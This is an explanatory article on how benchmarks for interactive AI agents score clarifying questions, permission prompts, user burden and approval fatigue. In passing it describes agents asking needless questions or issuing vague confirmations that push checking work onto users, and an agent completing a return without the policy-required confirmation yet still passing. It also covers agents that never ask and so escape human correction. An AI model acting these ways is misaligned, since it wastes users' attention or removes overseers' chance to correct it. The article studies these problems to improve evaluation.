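# User burden and interruption cost in the evaluation of interactive AI agents

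## Agents that ask, and the scores that judge them

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task for a person using tools such as a search engine, a booking system or a command line. An interactive agent can also stop partway to ask the person what they want or to request permission to continue. Each stop is called an interruption, and user burden is the time, effort and annoyance that interruptions cause.

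Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the result. Most of these rules measure only whether the agent finished the task. Evaluators can include user burden in the score by counting interruptions, capping them, or subtracting a penalty for each one. A penalty is appealing because it discourages interruptions without forbidding them. But some mistakes do far more harm than others, so it is far from clear that the same penalty for every interruption can separate an agent that checks with its user for good reason from one that is overly cautious.

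### Guess, look up, ask, or request permission

People rarely give complete instructions. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to book their usual restaurant for tomorrow, without specifying the restaurant, the time or the party size.

When a detail is missing, the agent can guess the most likely value and carry on. Much useful work depends on this, and developers want it. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on its published rules for model behaviour, the company expects a model working as an agent to fill in details by itself while carefully controlling side effects in the world.

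An agent can find the name of the user's usual restaurant in past reservations, and Ning and colleagues treat a question about it as redundant. But the agent has to read records carefully. A traveller whose old bookings are mostly window seats, but who has chosen the aisle for several months, probably wants the aisle now. An agent that counts all past bookings equally will get this wrong.

An agent can ask the user for details that no record holds, such as the hour and party size for a particular evening. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a request to cancel Sophia Silva's flight to show when an agent should look something up and when it should ask. The agent's search shows one reservation under that name but gives a count of two. The agent can open the second reservation with a read-only call, which changes nothing, so it doesn't need to ask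 the user whether that reservation exists. If both reservations fit the request equally well, however, further reading won't reveal which one the user meant, and the agent has to ask.

An agent can also request permission by showing the user the action it is about to take and waiting for a yes or no. The coding agents in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, work this way. They can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval every time they submit a computing job. They also always need approval to write elsewhere in the home directory, because changing a configuration file there could loosen their own permissions.

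When an action is reversible, Zhao and colleagues also let the agent act on a guess, then tell the user about its doubt while there is still time to undo the result.

### What a confirmation adds

An agent asks a question to get information, whereas it asks for confirmation mainly to get permission it did not already have. A confirmation may also provide information, since the user can say no. The two are easy to confuse because both reach the user as a message ending in a question mark.

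*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an airfare to distinguish knowing a price from having the authority to pay it. If the user has set a limit of $100, an agent that knows the current quote may pay $80 but not $120. At $120, more information will not help; the user has to raise the limit. In the paper's scheme, approval covers only the action and consequences shown at that moment, so approval of one passenger's seat does not extend to a companion's, and the approval lapses if the consequences change. Access to a system does not confer authority either. In an example from *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), being able to open a shared calendar does not give an agent the right to cancel another person's meeting.

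Informing an agent and authorising it sometimes overlap. A user who names the reservation to cancel does both at once. American agency law also connects the two. Zhao and colleagues note that an agent who should see that an instruction has conflicting readings ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

Some confirmations add nothing. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an agent that asks a customer to confirm the only order on the account with one that proposes a replacement product, which only the customer can approve. The paper uses "interruption" only for requests the agent chose to make, excluding those required by a company's rules. The broader sense, any stop that needs a response, is closer to what the user experiences.

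### How an interactive benchmark works

To test any of this, an evaluator needs a task with missing information and someone who has that information. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated shopping, music and other apps, defines such a task by four things: an instruction *I*, a starting state *S*₀ of the apps, a function *E* that checks the result, and a set *K* of facts that only the user knows. When *K* is empty, the agent can complete the task alone.

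They fill *K* by altering a complete task. For example, they might shorten an instruction to return the Nike shirt bought on 15 January to "the shirt I bought last week", make sure the order history contains several recent shirts, and move the word "Nike" into *K*. Another edit makes the goal impossible, for example by taking an item out of stock, so the agent has to report the problem and get a new goal. A third leaves one clear way to complete the task but raises the price steeply, so the agent should seek approval before buying.

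The agent uses a tool to send messages to a simulated user, a second language model that replies. Benchmark designers choose how much the simulated user reveals, which affects how much the agent can learn by asking. Chen and colleagues store *K* as pairs of questions and answers. Their simulated user checks whether the agent's message matches a pair. If it does, the simulated user gives the answer; otherwise, it tells the agent to decide for itself. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with pieces of the instruction removed, uses a simulated user that follows much the same policy.

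*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. Its tool replies "irrelevant question" unless the agent asks about one of the gaps that the researchers planted in a coding or database task. They also placed the gaps so that most come to light only once the work is under way, which keeps the agent from asking all its questions at the start.

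*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a widely used customer service benchmark, gives the simulated user more freedom. The user has a name, a goal, some preferences and sometimes a mood, and the conversation runs until the user ends it. A program then compares the final state of the company's database with the one correct outcome and checks the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed to hear. Nobody has to read the conversation, so the check is fast and repeatable. Sierra, the benchmark's developer, has kept this principle in *𝜏³-Bench*, where success in the banking tasks depends on correct changes to the database and not on how convincing the agent sounds.

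Errors in the answer key make such a check less reliable. The *τ-bench (airline, original)* entry on Princeton's HAL leaderboard carries a warning that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. Sierra has since revised tasks in that set.

### One flight from New York to Seattle

In one of the airline tasks, a simulated customer called Mia Li tells the agent that she needs a flight from New York to Seattle. Her other requirements are in hidden instructions: a one-way economy flight on 20 May, leaving no earlier than 11 in the morning, preferably direct, and the cheapest if there are several options. She has three bags, wants no insurance, and wants to pay by travel certificate as far as the rules allow. The simulated user is instructed not to volunteer any information.

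Yao and colleagues show a successful run in which the agent stops six times for a customer's reply. It first asks for her user ID, then asks in one message for the trip type, date, cabin, passengers and insurance. It looks up her profile and the direct flights and offers two, but both leave too early for her. It searches again and offers two flights with one stop, and she picks the cheaper one, at $255. The agent lists the full booking details and asks for a yes and a payment method. She wants to use two certificates, but the airline allows only one, so the agent proposes charging $250 to a certificate and $5 to her card, and books the flight after she says yes. The airline's policy requires an explicit yes before any change to the booking database.

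The agent never asked how many bags she had. It entered three, the free allowance for a gold member in economy, which matched her instructions by luck. The summary did list the bags, so she had a chance to object.

The program that checks the database gives this run full marks. It would give the same marks to an agent that got her user ID, guessed everything else correctly and booked without asking anything more, and to one that spread the conversation over fifteen separate questions. Trinh and colleagues criticize coding benchmarks for scoring a lucky guess as highly as a careful question. They add that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. The final database also doesn't show whether the user agreed to the change. Yao and colleagues themselves point out that an agent might process a return without the confirmation the policy requires and still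 pass.

Now change only who is on the other end. Suppose that the simulated user always answers, truthfully and at no charge. An agent can disregard any answer it hears, so hearing one cannot make its best available choice worse. Under a score that counts only success, an agent that asks about everything and uses the answers well never loses to one that asks selectively. (The 30 actions that τ-bench allows an agent per task are a limit of sorts, though a loose one.)

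Some benchmarks instead have no user to answer questions. Ning and colleagues point to personalisation tests that give the agent a user's history but nobody to consult. Asking a question in such a test wastes a step at best, and at worst ends the run with the task undone, so the best policy is always to choose the most likely value. An agent with consistent judgement about when to ask could therefore show no sign of wastefulness in the first test and look hopeless in the second, and neither result would be much evidence about its judgement.

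### Expected loss

A pass-or-fail score also doesn't measure how bad a failure was. The standard way to account for severity is expected loss, which is the probability that an action turns out wrong multiplied by its stakes, the amount lost if the action is wrong.

Say an agent is about to pay a $348 fare with a $500 certificate. The airline does not refund the remainder, so $152 disappears, a sum that Wang and colleagues use as their example of a consequence that needs its own approval. If there is one chance in ten that the customer would rather have paid by card and kept the certificate, the expected loss is a tenth of $152, or $15.20. Say the agent must also pick a seat, that its pick is wrong half the time, and that a wrong seat is worth $4 of annoyance. The expected loss there is $2. (The probabilities and the $4 are invented for the purpose.)

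This agent can ask one question, and the score counts a booking as correct only when both choices are right. If the two choices are independent, an agent that guesses at both succeeds 45 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.5). Asking about the seat raises that to 90 per cent, while asking about the certificate raises it only to 50 per cent. Success alone therefore favours the seat question, even though it saves $2 on average and the certificate question saves $15.20. Developers who tune an agent to its success rate will teach it to ask where it is least sure, regardless of how much a wrong guess would cost. Whether either saving justifies an interruption depends on how much the interruption burdens the customer, which these figures don't include.

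### Staying open to correction

The choice of score affects safety as well as convenience. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it is willing to let people intervene or shut it down, and people often get the chance to do so when the agent interrupts them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a setting in which the human can override the agent only at steps where the agent chose to ask. Developers who select agents using a score that never favors asking will tend to end up with agents that never ask, and in a setting like this one, nobody can correct them.

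Developers also consider it a failure when an agent hands work back to the user unnecessarily. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes checking in or asking more than necessary on simple agentic tasks in a list of faults. A companion list includes actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs models to reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Evaluators still have to work out what is appropriate in a given case, which they can't determine from task success alone.

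An agent can hand work back to the user by asking for oversight. If it asks only whether to proceed, without showing the exact effect of the action or the alternatives that remain, the user must either investigate or approve without that information. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that such vague confirmations shift the labour of checking onto the user without providing useful evidence to check with. A success score would give that agent full credit, and a count of its approval requests would make it look careful.

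## What an interruption costs a person

In the airfare example, asking about the seat saves the customer $2 on average. That saving probably justifies a few seconds of a chat they are already following, but not an alert on their phone during a job interview. The agent sends the same words either way, so a sensible penalty for asking has to reflect how the question affects the person who receives it.

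An interruption can take up a person's time, first to read and answer the request and then to get back into their own work. The agent's task may stop until they reply, which delays the result. Over many requests, they may also lose trust in the agent or stop reading its requests closely.

### Answering and waiting

The time a person spends answering is probably the easiest of these costs to measure, but a count of questions leaves it out. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues supplement the count with a separate cost and with people's own judgements of burden. Even short answers can add up. In *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, McFarlane and Latorella (2002) describe US Navy operators who identified aircraft and other craft on a ship's radar. During a 1996 exercise, these operators received an alert every 11.5 seconds on average.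 About nine in ten alerts were informational and took 5 to 10 seconds to review. The others called for action and took 30 to 60 seconds. The average alert therefore took between 7.5 and 15 seconds, so an operator who dealt with all of them had little or no time for anything else. McFarlane and Latorella warn that operators under heavy stress might stop using the alert tool.

The length of the delay depends heavily on where the user is when the request arrives. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. If someone goes to lunch a minute before the prompt appears, a request that takes five seconds to answer delays the task by an hour. The problem grows when sessions last for hours or a user runs several in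 parallel, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human review as the bottleneck in these cases.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical model in which several tasks share one person's attention, charges for delay, notification and answering separately. The agent tries to minimise the expected value of

Σ(*wC* + *cS* + *κQ*) + *ηH*

where the sum runs over the tasks. For each task, *C* is the number of periods until it is finished, *S* the number of searches the agent makes and *Q* the number of questions it submits. *H* is the total number of answers the person gives. The weight *w* is higher for urgent tasks, such as a supplier decision that holds up a purchase, and *c* covers computing and tools. Each question costs *κ* for notifying the person and each answer costs *η* for their time. If the agent finds the answer itself and withdraws the question before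 the person gets to it, *κ* is still due, because the notification has already done its damage.

However, the model does not account for fatigue from repeated questions. Within a task, every question has the same cost *κ*, no matter how many came before it or whether the person is idle or deep in thought.

### Getting back to work

People are slow to resume an interrupted task because their goal fades from memory while they attend to something else, according to an account that *Souffleur* (2026) summarises. Recalling the goal is easier if something on the screen reminds them of it, or if they were warned of the interruption and could rehearse where they were. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) reports an experiment by Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones at Cardiff University in which people doing a simple seven-step computer task took longer than normal over the next step after an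 interruption of only five seconds.

Programmers may lose far more time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes after an interruption to a bug fix and 30 to 60 minutes after one to architecture or security work. On those figures, the ten seconds spent answering an agent's question would be a tiny fraction of the time lost.

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), the best-known experiment on interrupted office work, Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a human resources manager clearing an inbox after a holiday. Each participant answered 12 emails without interruptions, 12 while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with questions on human resources, and 12 while the supervisor asked about unrelated things, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. The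 order varied between participants. The times below exclude time spent on the supervisor's questions.

| Condition | Minutes on email | Words per email | Stress (1–20) | Frustration (1–20) | Effort (1–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 22.8 | 31.5 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| Same topic | 20.3 | 29.2 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Different topic | 20.6 | 30.2 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

People worked faster when someone kept interrupting them, and they made no more mistakes. Mark and colleagues think they sped up, and wrote a little less, to make up for the time they expected to lose. They may still have slowed down just after each interruption and then more than recovered the loss, which would fit the Cardiff result. (The popular claim that people need 23 minutes to get back to work doesn't come from this experiment, which didn't measure resumption separately.)

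Interrupted participants reported more stress and frustration after only about 20 minutes of work. An evaluator who timed only the email work would miss this and conclude that the interruptions helped. The experiment couldn't show whether people would adapt over a full day or get steadily more worn out. The supervisor's relevant questions were about as stressful as the ones about hot dogs, so the experiment also gives little support to the idea that a question is less of a burden if it concerns what the person is already doing.

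Interruptions sometimes harm the work itself. McFarlane and Latorella describe a flight simulator study in which airline pilots' procedures were about 53 per cent more likely to contain errors when air traffic control interrupted them. They also cite research by Speier, Valacich and Vessey in which interruptions improved performance on simple tasks, apparently by making people concentrate, but harmed it on demanding ones.

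### Choosing the moment

In 1999, Microsoft researchers Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel described an early version of the Notification Platform, an alert system that tries to estimate the cost of an interruption from the user's situation. The system weighs that expected cost against the value of the information to decide whether and how to show an alert.

In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible explain how to put that cost in dollars. Users state what they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption in each situation, for instance a phone call during a presentation. A program then estimates which situation the user is in from their typing, open applications, calendar, microphone and camera. The expected cost of an interruption *D* is

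ECI(*D*) = Σⱼ *p*(*A*ⱼ | *E*) × *u*(*D*, *A*ⱼ)

where *p*(*A*ⱼ | *E*) is the probability of situation *A*ⱼ given the evidence *E*, and *u*(*D*, *A*ⱼ) is what the user would pay to avoid *D* in that situation. Suppose the airline customer would pay $4 to avoid an alert while concentrating and 50 cents otherwise. If there is a 70 per cent chance that they are concentrating, the expected cost is $2.95 and the $2 seat question isn't worth asking. If the chance is 10 per cent, the cost is 85 cents and the question is worth it. (The customer's figures are invented.)

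Horvitz and Apacible tested how well a program could learn to estimate the cost of interrupting someone. They recorded two people in their offices for five hours each, then had them watch the video and label the cost of interruption throughout as low, medium or high. One person's level changed about every minute and a half, and the other's about every 17 seconds. A separate model for each person picked the correct level 73 and 64 per cent of the time, compared with 53 and 37 per cent for always guessing that person's most common level. These scores probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices and picked the test slices at random, so most of them were right beside a training slice with the same label.

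When Horvitz and Apacible applied each person's model to the other person, accuracy dropped to 28 and 32 per cent, worse than always guessing the most common level. A model trained on three people did better, at 55 and 66 per cent, but its training data included the two people it was tested on. Two office workers are a very small sample, but the email experiment also suggests that people differ. Two personality measures, openness to new experience and need for structure, accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in how long people spent on interrupted work.

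An agent can also leave the timing to the user. McFarlane and Latorella give the example of a robot driver that needs instructions while its supervisor is chatting with a passenger. The robot can interrupt at once, or announce that it has a question and let the supervisor decide when to hear it. It can also send the question through an intermediary, such as a handheld device that determines when to deliver it, or save its questions for a fixed time, perhaps every 15 minutes. McFarlane compared these methods in an experiment with a demanding computer task. People performed best on every measure when they could choose when to take the interruption, except where small differences in how promptly they handled it were critical. Immediate interruption was best in that case.

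Recent work on coding assistants also suggests that timing matters. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days as they used an assistant that volunteered suggestions during their normal work. Developers took up 52 per cent of the 155 suggestions made just after they had committed a change (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). They took up 31 per cent of the 39 suggestions made just after they had rejected an edit by the AI, and dismissed 62 per cent.

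Those offers differed in content as well as timing. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished code, while after a rejected edit it offered more help of a kind the developer had just turned down. The assistant also stepped in 35 times because a request was ambiguous, which is the closest the study comes to a clarifying question. Developers engaged with 46 per cent of these 35 interventions, dismissed 23 per cent and ignored the rest.

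### Users of a deployed agent

Laboratory studies last minutes or days. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people used Claude Code over several months. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Users also cut in on the agent more often as they gained experience, in about 9 per cent of turns, up from 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks something or the user stops it. Here the user is interrupting the agent.)

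Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This fits both trends and suggests that these users found step-by-step approval a poor use of their attention. But Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the early caution may only show that newcomers hadn't changed their settings. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, and may have differed from other users at the start.

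The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of stops. Another 21 per cent were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13 per cent to clarify a vague request, 12 per cent to get missing credentials or access, and 11 per cent to get approval before acting.

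These reasons aren't equally good. An agent without a password has to get it from someone, but it could often have chosen between two approaches by itself. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and the figures don't show how often an answer changed what the agent did next. (Claude also did the classifying.)

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It reports that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

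Such a rate does not prove fatigue, because attentive users can also produce it. Suppose users accept 97 per cent of prompts. If 3 per cent of prompts should be refused, users could be reading every one and refusing exactly the right ones. If 20 per cent should be refused, they could be catching only 15 per cent of those.

Many permission prompts seem needless. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that prompts fell by 84 per cent when Claude Code could act without asking inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what it can damage. If a properly configured sandbox can replace a prompt, the user lost little by approving the prompt without reading it.

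The August 2026 post also gives direct evidence of inattention. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and swap one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

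Because the researchers planted the command, they knew the right answer, which can't be learned from an acceptance rate. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised where the command appeared, and testers who had reached their fiftieth prompt may have differed from the others. The company published the result to support its decision to replace manual prompts as the default. Willison (2026), a software developer, wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims but agrees that confirmation fatigue is real.

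Fatigue doesn't seem to make people approve everything. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, against 3 per cent of its permission requests. Perhaps plans are more often wrong, or easier to judge than a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine even though the script could contain anything. Of the paper's 290 user reports, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

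Even careful people ration their attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. That may be reasonable if the action is harmless. But developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, so ignorance of the risk is an unlikely explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against mistaking repeated approval for growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

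Habit and earned trust are hard to tell apart over longer periods as well. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while average comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become lenient. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to comment less. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the study didn't directly measure code quality.

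Needless prompts probably make users less attentive. Someone who has just seen fifty harmless commands reasonably expects the next one to be harmless and reads it less carefully, so the prompt is less useful. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous and would do $1,000 of damage. With the testers' catch rates, a prompt early in the session prevents an expected loss of $1.70 (0.01 × 0.17 × $1,000), while the same prompt after fifty others prevents only 50 cents. If each prompt costs the user $1 of time and attention, only the early one is worth showing. The damage and the $1 are invented, but the catch rates imply the same proportional fall whatever the stakes. A needless prompt therefore wastes the user's time and also weakens the protection from later prompts, an effect that a fixed cost per interruption leaves out.

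## Counting questions and measuring the effort they take

Evaluators have to decide what counts as an interruption before they can penalize an agent for it. Zhang and colleagues count a message once if it contains one or more discretionary requests, which are requests for user input that the agent could have done without. These include clarifying questions, optional confirmations and offers of extra help. An instruction such as "tell me which size you want" also counts, even though it has no question mark.

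A language model makes the decision after reading the message, the earlier conversation and the company's written policy. To check the model's decisions, two people labelled the same 100 cases. The model agreed with them 91 per cent of the time on average, and they agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time. Agreement was good, but every disagreement was about whether to count a message against the agent at all, so these counts are slightly imprecise even with detailed written rules.

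### Four awkward cases

Zhang and colleagues count a message as one interruption even if it asks several questions, such as the travel date, the cabin and the number of passengers. Messages like this are common. With no limit on questions, their customer service agents made an average of 2.84 interruptions per session, containing 5.39 separate questions. When the researchers allowed only one message, the share of messages with more than one question rose from 53 to 64 per cent.

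Whether several questions sent in one message should count as one depends on what takes the user's effort. For someone absorbed in other work, most of the burden may come from stopping, so three questions in one message are much better than three separate alerts, and counting messages is the better measure. Someone already in the chat who has to find a different document for each answer does about three times the work for three questions as for one, so counting questions is more suitable.

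Requests that company rules require are exempt, which makes sense because an agent that follows the rules shouldn't score worse than one that breaks them. In the New York to Seattle booking, the request for Mia Li's user ID wouldn't count, and the request for a final yes probably wouldn't either. The message that asked for both a yes and a payment method would count, since one optional request makes the whole message count. Of the six times the agent stopped to ask her something, four would probably count.

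The exemption is fair to the agent but leaves out many of the requests that users have to handle. Sessions with no limit averaged 3.44 exempt requests, more than the number of chargeable ones. In telecom support, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sent about 1.6 chargeable messages per session and nearly 12 exempt ones. An evaluator who saw only the chargeable count would think this agent demanded little of users. The exemption also affects comparisons between agents. A one-question budget cuts the cost that Zhang and colleagues measure by 73 per cent, but by only 38 per cent if each exempt request also counts as one unit.

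Progress reports count toward the user's burden only if they ask for something. "I've found your order" isn't counted, but adding "shall I check the delivery date too?" makes it a request. Mentioning a later confirmation doesn't count either, because the agent hasn't asked for it yet. People still have to read the uncounted messages, as the Navy operators did with their informational alerts.

A question counts each time the agent asks it. In one set of telecom runs, with an agent that kept no lasting memory of earlier answers, 49 of 59 redundant requests were for a phone number the user had already given. But some repeats are necessary. If a fare has gone up since the user approved it, the agent has to ask again, and an evaluator who identified repeats only by their wording would wrongly penalise it.

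No single count handles all four cases well, but evaluators can easily report several: all the stops, the stops the agent chose to make, and the number of separate questions.

### The user-attention cost

A plain count also treats a necessary question and a pointless one alike. Zhang and colleagues therefore add two surcharges. For a session in which the agent makes discretionary requests *q*, the user-attention cost is

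*A* = Σ [1 + *k*₁*e*(*q*) + *k*₂*w*(*q*)]

Reading effort is *e*(*q*) = 1 − *r*(*q*)/20, where *r* is a readability score from 0 to 20. Avoidability is *w*(*q*) = 1 − *v*(*q*)/10, where *v* is a value score from 0 to 10. Both weights, *k*₁ and *k*₂, are set to 1, so each request counts for between 1 and 3 units.

A second language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, gives the scores. For readability, it considers whether the user can tell what the agent needs and why, whether the message asks for one thing, how hard it is to answer, how concrete any requested action is, and how concise the wording is. For value, it sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so a question can't score well just because it happened to turn up something useful. A question has high value only if it meets four criteria:

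- the answer isn't already in the conversation;
- the agent can't find it with its tools;
- the agent needs it for the task;
- the user is able to supply it.

Suppose a shopper asks for running shoes without giving a size, and the agent asks for it. With a readability of 16 and a value of 8, the question costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. Suppose the agent then asks what the shoes cost, although the price is on the product page. The question is very easy to read, so it scores 19 for readability, but only 1 for value. It costs 1 + 0.05 + 0.9 = 1.95 units. (The scores are illustrative.)

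The pointless question adds about 40 per cent more to the burden score than the good one, but two good questions add more than one pointless one. This is reasonable, since good questions take time too, and it means the score mostly reflects how many questions the agent asks. In the sessions with no limit, the average request added about 1.56 units, of which 1 was the fixed amount for any request. An agent can lower its score by asking better questions, but it can usually lower it further by asking fewer.

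The formula also favours bundling questions into one message. One message counts as at most 3 units of effort and three messages count as at least 3, so three questions never count as more effort together than apart, however confusing the combined message is.

The formula doesn't directly account for stakes. In customer service, the value score depends on how much the answer should change what the agent does next. A question about a $4 seat preference and one about a certificate that could cost the customer $152 might both score 8, since only the customer has the answer the agent needs. A final check before a costly action could score badly if the customer has already said what they want. The score is useful for identifying questions the agent could have answered itself, but it doesn't measure how much a mistake would have mattered.

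### Which conversations seem tiring

Zhang and colleagues tested the cost measure against human judgement. Two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations without knowing which agent or condition had produced them. Both conversations in a pair came from the same task and the same underlying model. In 60 pairs, the agents asked different numbers of questions. In the other 60, they asked the same number, the conversations were of similar length, and the costs differed by at least 0.5 units.

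For each pair of conversations, the annotators chose which was more tiring overall, then which had the more burdensome questions. They could answer "same" but rarely did. The table excludes those answers and shows how often the rest matched each measure's ranking. Guessing would match half the time.

| Pairs and measure | More burdensome questions | More tiring overall |
|---|---|---|
| Different counts, full cost | 90.8% | 62.5% |
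| Equal counts, full cost | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Equal counts, question value alone | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Equal counts, reading effort alone | 62.7% | 57.3% |
| Equal counts, words in the questions | 49.6% | 56.7% |

When the counts differed, the annotators nearly always found the larger number of questions more burdensome. But they often didn't find the conversation as a whole more tiring, so the count is a weak guide to how tiring a conversation is. When the counts were equal, the conversation with the higher interruption cost was the more tiring one in 75 per cent of answers (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 65 to 85 per cent). The value score accounts for nearly all of this result.

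The overall judgement is the better test because its instructions did not mention frequency, readability or justification, the factors that make up the cost. The instructions for judging the questions told annotators to consider all three, so some agreement between those judgements and the cost is built in.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that questions not worth asking, rather than long ones, make conversations tiring. There is decent evidence that unworthy questions are tiring, but less that long ones aren't, because reading effort differed little within the equual-count pairs. The typical gap was 0.10 units, compared with 0.70 for value. People may well find a dense, jargon-filled question exhausting, but few of these pairs would have shown it.

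The conversations also differed in ways other than their questions. An agent that asks for information it already has may make other mistakes, and those could tire a reader too. A cleaner test would replace one useful question in a conversation with an avoidable one and change nothing else.

### Effort classes in UserVille

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures effort by what the user would have to do to answer a question. Its test environment, UserVille, makes precise software engineering and web research tasks vague, cutting the average software request from 194 words to 11. A simulated user keeps the precise version and sorts each of the agent's questions into one of three classes.

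| Class | What answering involves | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | The answer is in the precise request | None |
| Medium effort | The answer isn't there, and the user thinks about it before saying they don't know | 0.1 |
| High effort | The user would have to do extra work, such as reading documentation or inspecting code | 0.5 |

An agent also earns a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are low effort. The task score runs from 0 to 1, so one high-effort question can take away half of a perfect score.

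UserVille doesn't penalize easy questions, so an agent could ask ten of them and still collect the bonus. Zhang and colleagues would count at least 10 units if those questions came in separate messages. UserVille's approach makes sense if the work of answering is the main burden, but much less sense for someone who has to stop what they are doing ten times.

For evaluation, Sun and colleagues replace the penalties with a pass or fail grade. They classify each session by its most demanding question, and the session passes only if that question is low-effort. A session with one medium-effort question therefore fails, just as a session with five does.

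UserVille also counts a session as high effort if the agent gives a wrong answer to a vague request without having asked anything, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake. This is a good idea because the user-attention cost of an agent that never asks is zero, however much work its errors create, and those errors affect only the separate task score. But an agent can avoid the high-effort label by asking one easy question and then giving the same wrong answer. It would be better to count the work of fixing a mistake whether or not the agent asked first.

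Sun and colleagues used these rewards to train an open model, Seed-OSS-36B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks repeatedly and learns from its scores. They also trained a version without the effort reward. In the main test, the models had to find the functions in a codebase that needed changing.

| Model | Task score | Sessions passing on effort |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7% |
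| Trained with all rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% |
| Trained without the effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8% |

Training without the effort reward made the model much better at the task but slightly worse at sparing the user effort. As training went on, it asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions, which Sun and colleagues describe as over-relying on the user. This is to be expected when training does not penalise questions. Removing the reward had a much smaller effect in web research, where 47.7 per cent of sessions passed with it and 44.8 per cent without it.

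The penalties seem to have affected the agent's questions more than the bonus did. In preliminary experiments with neither penalties nor the bonus, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and 51 per cent of them were good. Penalties alone cut this to 0.81 questions, of which 90 per cent were good. Adding the bonus raised the number to 1.10, with 93 per cent good. Sun and colleagues chose the size of the penalties by trial, so 0.1 and 0.5 aren't estimates of how much a question burdens a user.

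UserVille also gives its simulated users different preferences about being asked questions. Some want all the questions at once, some will take only one at a time, and some don't want any. One type wants at least three. The researchers invented these preferences, but real people probably vary in similar ways, and no fixed penalty per message could suit them all.

### UserVille's agent with real users

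Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work on 100 software tasks with three agents: the trained model, the same model before training, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The trained model asked questions in 98 per cent of sessions, compared with 35 per cent for the others. Users said it asked about the right number of questions 79 per cent of the time. They complained of too few questions more often with the other two agents than with the trained model.

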